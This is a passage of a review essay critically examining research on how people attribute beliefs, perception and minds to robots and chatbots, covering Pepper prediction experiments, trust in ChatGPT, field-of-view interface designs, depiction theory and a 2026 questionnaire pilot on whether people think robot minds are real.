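It isn't clear what they learned, either. The ball changed sides in every trial, so Pepper switched arms each time, whether it was always right or always wrong. Someone who noticed only this could have predicted every later answer without thinking about what the robot could see. By the standard Thellman and Ziemke set in 2019, the experiment shows that people got better at predicting the robot, but not that they did it by attributing the right beliefs to it. Moving the ball in an irregular order would have helped to distinguish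 attributing beliefs from noticing the pattern.

In the fourth experiment, another 32 people saw the same three videos as the uninformed group, but read a statement about the robot's abilities before each. Before the blackout video, for example, they read that the robot could see through structures that are opaque to humans. They made 24 correct predictions out of 38 (63%), compared with 16 out of 36 (44%) for the uninformed group. The difference was not significant (p = .106), and Thellman and Ziemke concluded that verbal information might not help much.

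That is a weak basis for doubting that written information helps. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 4 percentage points worse to 41 points better, so a large benefit remains possible. If the true gain were 19 points, an experiment of this size would detect it only just over a third of the time. The paper also reports an effect size of φ = .32, but its counts give about .19.

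Information did significantly improve predictions in the blackout trial, by 42 percentage points (p = .020). This was one of three comparisons, and it would narrowly miss significance after a Bonferroni correction. Still, one would most expect information to help in this trial, because few people would otherwise guess that a robot can see through a blackout curtain. If most people already assumed that Pepper could not locate the ball by sound, telling them so would have made little difference.

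The statements may also have confused participants, who read that the robot could see through opaque structures, then that it could not see through transparent ones, and finally that it could not see through opaque ones. The robot's appearance did not change. A fairer test of written information would describe one robot consistently.

### Did the robot know it was being tricked?

Thellman and Ziemke cite Ziemke's *Understanding Robots* (2020) to support the point that people cannot fully understand a robot if they can't tell what it perceives. In *Understanding Social Robots* (2023), Ziemke notes that many researchers think robots' bodies and sensors let them avoid some of the philosophical problems of traditional AI, including its supposed lack of intentionality. But sensors don't make a robot understandable to the people around it, who still have to guess what it has perceived.

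Clear movements don't solve this problem either. *Toward an Interaction-Centered Approach to Robot Trustworthiness* (2025) distinguishes legible movements, which help an observer work out a robot's goal, from predictable ones, which match what someone who already knows the goal would expect. A robot arm could reach for a cup legibly and predictably without anyone being able to tell whether the robot has noticed a hand next to the cup.

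People sometimes also have to judge what a robot knows about other minds. In the 2024 experiment by Thellman and colleagues, 155 people watched an online video of a robot keeping track of a ball under one of two cups. A person moved the ball twice while deliberately distracting the robot. Nineteen percent of participants predicted that the robot would still find the ball. The researchers took this as a sign that these participants implicitly attributed a second-order belief to the robot, namely that the person was trying to deceive it.

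A simpler possible explanation, though, is that some participants thought the robot could see to the side or hear the cups move. They would then have predicted that it would find the ball even if they didn't think it understood the trick. The perceptual belief problem therefore affects researchers too, since researchers can't infer what people think a robot knows about others' intentions without knowing what those people think it can perceive.

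The prediction was still related to how people behaved. According to Thellman and de Graaf, participants who attributed the second-order belief to the robot were less willing to accept unfair offers from it when they later negotiated over how to divide resources. About 30 of the 155 participants were in this group, and they were not randomly assigned to it, so people who expect a robot to be clever may also be tougher negotiators.

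### When trust follows attribution

People may trust a machine more if they attribute a mind to it. In 2014, Waytz, Heafner and Epley found that people trusted a self-driving car more when it had human-like features such as a name, a gender and a voice. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025) point out in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models* that such features can raise trust even when they are unrelated to the vehicle's abilities.

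Colombatto and her co-authors tested which attributions are associated with trust, using ChatGPT instead of a robot. They asked 410 American adults how capable ChatGPT was of 20 mental states and whether it was conscious. In a separate task, participants judged which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, saw what they were told was ChatGPT's answer, and could then change their own answer.

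People who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT (such as reasoning, planning and knowledge) were more likely to take its advice, while those who attributed more feelings to it were slightly less likely to. People who saw ChatGPT as conscious were more likely to say they trusted it in general, but no more likely to take its advice. The link between attributing mental states and trust therefore depends on which states people attribute and on whether researchers measure what people say or what they do. The study can't show that attributing intelligence caused people to follow the advice.

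The advice actually came from earlier human participants and was right 62% of the time, about as often as people's own first answers. When it conflicted with their own answer, participants switched 58% of the time, and their overall accuracy hardly changed. Those who happened to get better advice were no more likely to follow it, but they had little chance to learn how good it was because the task did not show them the correct populations.

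*Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) provides more direct evidence of unwarranted trust. In the first experiment, 113 people watched a person and a "robot" decide which of two noisy images contained a faint pattern. The researchers generated both sets of choices in the same way, so the two performed equally well. Participants still thought the robot was more confident (54 against 46 on a 100-point scale) and rated it more competent and trustworthy.

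A later experiment found the same when the agents differed only in being labeled a person or a computer algorithm. It may be reasonable to expect a machine to be good at spotting patterns before seeing it perform, but participants in these experiments watched each agent make 88 choices before giving their final ratings of trust. The gap in perceived confidence narrowed as they watched, so they learned something, but they still trusted the machine more at the end.

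### Showing people what a robot can see

If people misjudge what a robot perceives, designers could try to show them what it perceives. *The Robot Olympics* (2022), presented at a robotics conference in Naples, addressed how to estimate and influence people's beliefs about what a robot can perceive. In a paper that Linköping University lists as *Making Robot Ecologies Visible* (2026), Thellman, Riccardo Spagnuolo and colleagues work toward a taxonomy of interface designs. They draw on the ideas of the psychologist James Gibson, who studied perception in terms of what an environment allows an animal to do.

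Wang and colleagues used such a design. They had previously found that people expected a robot to pass them a cup that was outside its field of view. This time, 41 people built a model aeroplane using parts and tools on a table in front of Pepper. For each item they needed, they had to guess whether the robot could see it. If they thought it could, they asked Pepper to hand it over. Otherwise, they said they would fetch it themselves.

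Participants wore a headset that added virtual objects to their view of the real robot. One design gave Pepper deeper eye sockets, and another put blocks beside its eyes. A third extended panels from the eyes to the table, and a fourth placed blocks on the table itself to mark the edges of what the robot could see. The percentages fit one guess per person for each design, which gives these counts:

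| What participants saw | Correct guesses |
|---|---|
| Pepper with nothing added | 27 of 41 (66%) |
| Deeper eye sockets | 35 of 41 (85%) |
| Blocks beside the eyes | 29 of 41 (71%) |
| Panels from the eyes to the table | 17 of 21 (81%) |
| Blocks on the table | 19 of 20 (95%) |

Wang and colleagues concluded that all four designs improved accuracy. The blocks beside the eyes added only two correct guesses out of 41, which could easily be chance. They compared each design with the 50% expected from guessing, not with Pepper with nothing added. Everyone saw the table designs last, so practice may have contributed to the high scores, although the experimenters never told participants whether they had guessed correctly.

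The blocks on the table look the most promising, and they improve on the written statements in the 2020 experiment. Someone who reads that Pepper has a narrow field of view still has to work out whether it can see a particular screwdriver, whereas the blocks show this directly. For the same reason, good guesses with the blocks don't prove that people understood Pepper's vision any better, or that they would do well once the blocks were gone.

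Participants who saw Pepper with nothing added were nearly as confident as those who had help. They rated their confidence at 5.7 out of 7 on average, although a third of them guessed wrong. All four people who guessed wrong with the extended panels seem to have mistaken them for beams showing where Pepper was looking, when the panels marked what it could not see.

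## The 2026 pilot study on whether people believe robot minds are real

In 2019, Thellman and Ziemke claimed that people can predict a robot's behavior by attributing beliefs to it without thinking it really has any, as they can with Donald Duck. The two researchers knew of no evidence that people's opinions about whether robots really have beliefs affect these predictions. But few researchers had looked for such evidence, and those opinions play a larger role in other accounts of how people deal with robots.

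### Robots as depictions

In *Social robots as depictions of social agents* (2023), the psychologist Herbert Clark and the language researcher Kerstin Fischer try to explain why people chat with robots and grow fond of them while knowing that they are machines, which they call the social artifact puzzle. Clark and Fischer think that people are pretending, and that they treat a social robot as a depiction of an agent, as they would a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy.

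On their account, every depiction involves three scenes. With Michelangelo's *David*, the first is a piece of marble in a gallery in Florence. The second is the statue, which consists only of the features of the marble that represent something, such as the shape of the hand but not damage to the surface. The third is the scene that viewers imagine, in which David prepares to attack Goliath. Viewers distinguish the three scenes but know how they correspond, so they can describe the same hand as marble, as too large, or as holding a stone.

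The humanoid robot Asimo likewise involves a machine, a prop and a character. The machine is made of metal and plastic, the prop is the machine seen as a figure with a head and arms, and the character is a humanlike being who kicks footballs. Someone who plays football with Asimo pretends to play with the character while understanding that a machine is moving the foot. The pretence can have real results, such as the ball moving.

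This explains some otherwise odd behaviour. In one recording, a robot called Smooth serves water to three Danes and says "Cheers!" in English. One of them, whom Clark and Fischer call Beth, lifts her glass and answers "Cheers", although the robot has no arms and cannot drink. She then turns to her friends and speaks Danish, which would be rude in front of a person. If Smooth is a depiction, Beth can play along one moment and drop the pretence the next. People can also decline to play along. In one study 97% of participants returned a robot's greeting, but in another only 40% returned a robotic wheelchair's.

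The account can also explain contradictory answers. In a 2012 study by Kahn and colleagues, 90 children and teenagers spent 15 minutes with a robot called Robovie. Afterwards, 60% said it had feelings, but 89% said a person could sell it. Clark and Fischer suggest that the participants were attributing feelings to the character but were referring to the machine when they said it could be sold.

### A simpler explanation?

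Ziemke and Thellman (2023), in *How puzzling is the social artifact puzzle?*, replied that there was not much of a puzzle. Treating a robot as an agent with beliefs and intentions can make it easier to predict, so it is not irrational to do this while knowing that the robot is a machine.

Ziemke and Thellman agreed that the three scenes make sense when a depiction clearly differs from what it depicts. Viewers of *The Empire Strikes Back* understand that Luke Skywalker is in pain when he loses his hand and that the actor Mark Hamill is not. But they could not tell whether a driverless car at a crossing depicts a human driver, an ordinary car with a driver, or a driverless car. They thought it simpler to distinguish only between the physical car and what the pedestrian attributes to it.

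Clark and Fischer answered that the pedestrian and the car are not interacting socially, because they do not communicate. This protects their theory by limiting it to robots that communicate, but the limit is awkward. If the car displayed a message telling the pedestrian to cross, the theory would presumably count the car as a depiction, but she would still wonder whether it had seen her.

They also objected that attribution is one-sided. People can attribute whatever they like to a car, but viewers of *David* try to work out what Michelangelo intended, and people should likewise try to work out what a robot's designers intended. Designers do use names, voices and faces to suggest a character, which the attribution account barely covers. But the intended character may be a poor guide to what a robot will do, just as Pepper's large eyes are a poor guide to what it can see.

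They also object that no list of traits adds up to an individual. This objection seems not to apply to Ziemke and Thellman, whose pedestrian wonders whether a particular car has seen her.

The two accounts are more alike than they appear in the exchange, since Clark and Fischer accept that people can take the intentional stance toward Asimo's character. Ziemke and Thellman's account is simpler partly because it explains less, leaving out why Beth answered the toast and then turned away. They concede that researchers know relatively little about how attribution works.

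Other commentators thought that people do more than pretend. Eng, Chi and Gray wrote that people see robots as "real social agents", especially when interacting with them. Clark and Fischer replied that if people see a robot "as" a real agent, it must not be one, and so it only depicts one. That doesn't follow, because a duck that lands beside a wooden decoy sees it as a duck but doesn't recognise it as a depiction. Whether people make a similar mistake about robots depends on what they believe, which we can't tell from the wording.

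### What does it take to attribute a belief?

Edoardo Datteri argued in 2025 that researchers cannot set people's beliefs aside as easily as Thellman and Ziemke had. In his view, a person attributes a mental state to a robot only if they believe the robot really has it. Saying that the robot has it is neither necessary nor enough, because people can attribute mental states silently and can say things they don't mean literally.

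By this definition Maria, who says that the office robot thinks the cups are on the left, may not have attributed anything to it. Datteri describes several views that she might hold, which he calls folk-ontological stances:

| Stance | What Maria thinks about the robot's belief |
|---|---|
| Realism | The robot really has it. |
| Eliminativism | The robot does not have it. |
| Reductionism | The robot has only a non-mental state, such as a stored position, that makes her remark reasonable. |
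| Fictionalism | The robot has it only within a story or a game. |
| Agnosticism | She has no belief either way. |

Some of these positions can be combined. For example, most people are both fictionalists and eliminativists about Sherlock Holmes. Datteri classifies Clark and Fischer's theory as fictionalist.

He treats instrumentalism separately because it is a decision, not a belief. Maria may choose to reason as if the robot had beliefs because this helps her predict it, whatever she thinks about its mind. Philosophers call this acceptance, which means treating a claim as true for some purpose, as a defence lawyer can do with a client's innocence without believing in it.

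Much of this disagreement is about the word "attribute". Thellman and Ziemke could keep their 2019 claim by saying that Maria uses a supposed belief to predict what the robot will do, which she can do by accepting it. The remaining question, whether her stance changes her predictions, is empirical.

Whether people think a robot's beliefs are real might affect what they expect it to do. If Maria thinks the robot's "belief" is only a stored position, she will expect it to drive to the left-hand cupboard and perhaps get stuck there. If she thinks it really has beliefs, she may also expect it to find the cupboard empty and conclude that the cups are in the dishwasher. Datteri has no evidence of such an effect. He suggests, more specifically, that people's stances influence how humanlike a robot's mind seems to them, which could affect how they interact with it.

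### Asking people what they believe

For the 2026 pilot, Thellman, Ziemke, Datteri and Klara Bergsten gave a questionnaire in Swedish to 67 people aged 18 to 60 (median 27) and excluded one who failed a control question. In earlier studies, people often had to answer yes or no, and most denied that robots have minds. In the pilot, people could also answer that they didn't know, and they answered separate questions about today's robots and about robots in principle, including future ones.

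Participants chose the statement that best matched their view. The realist statement about today's robots was that they "have thoughts and intentions", and the anti-realist one was that they "lack genuine thoughts and intentions". The agnostic statement was "I don't know whether today's robots have thoughts and intentions". Anti-realism here is what Datteri calls eliminativism.

| Stance | Today's robots | Robots in principle |
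|---|---|---|
| Anti-realist | 47 (71.2%) | 34 (51.5%) |
| Agnostic | 16 (24.2%) | 20 (30.3%) |
| Realist | 3 (4.5%) | 12 (18.2%) |

Significantly fewer people were anti-realists about robots in principle than about today's robots (p = .002), and significantly more were realists (p = .003).

Clark and Fischer had predicted that a pedestrian, if asked, would deny that a driverless car could really "see" her or have "intentions". Most participants in the pilot denied that today's robots have thoughts and intentions, but 19 of the 66 did not. Clark and Fischer's pretence theory can allow for a few people who believe robot minds are real, but it does not explain why a quarter of the adults were unsure. Young participants had been similarly hesitant about the robot Robovie, with 38% unwilling to say whether it was a living being.

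The sample can't show how common these views are. Thellman and colleagues used a convenience sample, and almost half of the participants were students. Even with a random sample of 66 people, the 95% confidence interval for the share who are anti-realists about today's robots would run from about 59% to 81%. The researchers found no significant link between people's stance and their experience with robots, but only about five participants rated their experience as high, so they could easily have missed a link.

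The wording may explain part of the difference between answers about today's robots and answers about robots in principle. In the published English translation, the word "genuine" appears only in the anti-realist statement about today's robots. Someone who thinks that robots have artificial thoughts could agree that they lack genuine ones, but would have to reject the later statement that robots "cannot have thoughts and intentions". Everyone answered about today's robots first, which may have encouraged some to give a different answer about future ones.

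Thellman and colleagues chose "thoughts and intentions" over "mind" because "mind" can also suggest feelings and sensations. However, a person might believe that a robot has intentions but no thoughts, and people may disagree about what thinking is. Realists about today's robots explained that robots could count as thinkers on some definitions, and some agnostics found "thinking" ambiguous. Anti-realists often said that robots merely follow programs or lack biology or consciousness. Two participants could agree on everything a robot does and still answer differently. Thellman and colleagues plan to avoid the phrase "thoughts and intentions" in their next study.

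### Belief or acceptance?

The pilot also tested whether people would change their minds after reflection. Participants rated 15 statements about thinking, such as "Insects can think" and "Thinking requires a nervous system", and then chose again between the three views of robots in principle. Sixty of the 66 gave the same answer: 31 of the 34 anti-realists, 19 of the 20 agnostics and 10 of the 12 realists.

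Thellman and colleagues cautiously suggest that the answers may therefore express beliefs rather than acceptances. They reason that people hold acceptances deliberately and revise them in light of new evidence, while beliefs arise spontaneously and resist revision.

This is weak evidence because the 15 statements contained no arguments or new facts about robots, so they gave people little reason to reconsider what they had accepted. Participants had also answered the same question earlier in the questionnaire and may have wanted to be consistent.

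The reasoning is also doubtful. Maria's belief about where the cup is changes as soon as she sees a colleague move it, but a lawyer may go on accepting a client's innocence throughout a trial, whatever the evidence. Thellman and colleagues acknowledge that the reflection was short and generic, and they want to use more direct measures of belief and acceptance.

Another problem is that the pilot adopts Datteri's definition of attribution as belief, although the 2019 paper had treated attribution and belief as separate questions.

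The new definition fits poorly with the pilot's purpose, which was to find out whether people assume that the mental states they attribute to robots are real. If attributing a state means believing that the robot has it, everyone who attributes a state must think it is real, so the question has only one possible answer. The definition also implies that the 47 anti-realists attribute no thoughts or intentions to any of today's robots, even if they readily say that a robot lawnmower wants to avoid a tree. The results are easier to interpret under Thellman and Ziemke's earlier usage.

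The pilot did not test the 2019 claim about prediction. Participants did not watch a robot or predict what one would do, so the pilot cannot show whether realists and anti-realists would have predicted differently.

### Do such beliefs change how people see robots?

Some evidence suggests that beliefs about robots affect perception. In *Social perception of robots is shaped by beliefs about their minds*, Momen, Hugenberg and Wiese (2024) examined whether people process a face differently depending on whether they believe it belongs to a real person or an android. They built on the finding that turning a picture upside down impairs recognition of faces more than recognition of objects, which lets researchers measure whether people are processing something as a face. As their title indicates, they concluded that beliefs make a difference.

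This suggests that such beliefs can have effects, but it does not refute Thellman and Ziemke, whose claim was about predicting behaviour, not recognising faces. Believing that a face belongs to an android also does not mean believing that the android has no mind, as the pilot's realists show.

*Beyond human-likeness* (2024) suggests that what people know about a robot may influence whether they attribute a mind to it at least as much as the robot's features do. The researchers call this finding preliminary. Knowledge about a robot can also change what people expect it to do without changing whether they think its mind is real. A better test would be to give people the same information about what a robot can do, vary only whether they believe its mind is real, and ask them to predict its behaviour.

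### What Ziemke and Thellman think about robot minds

Thellman and Ziemke's experiments do not depend on whether robots really have minds, but both have written about the question. In their 2019 paper, they listed Ziemke among those who treat intentionality, the capacity of mental states to be about something, as a biological property, and contrasted this group with Dennett and McCarthy, who do not.

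Ziemke developed this view in 2023, arguing that the intentionality of artificial bodies differs fundamentally from that of living ones. He distinguishes the intentionality people ascribe to a robot from the intrinsic intentionality a living being has whether or not anyone interprets it.

He concludes that people need to suspend both disbelief and belief. A pedestrian has to suspend her disbelief to ask whether a driverless car has seen her and means to stop. She also has to suspend her belief so she does not assume it sees the street as a human driver would. This advice is useful even to someone who rejects Ziemke's view of intentionality, because the car's sensors differ from a driver's senses whether or not the car has a mind.

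Thellman's 2025 conference paper *Does AI have beliefs?*, listed by Linköping University, makes a case for "similarity-based criteria of belief ascription". These criteria presumably compare an AI system with beings that clearly have beliefs, so the answer would depend largely on which similarities count. The difference that Ziemke describes would weigh against robots if having a living body is one of them, but some robots might qualify if similar behaviour is enough.

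*Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"* defends a view closer to the second option. On this view, whether something has a belief depends entirely on its actual and potential behaviour and its conscious experience. A robot's circuits would then matter only through what they lead it to do or experience.
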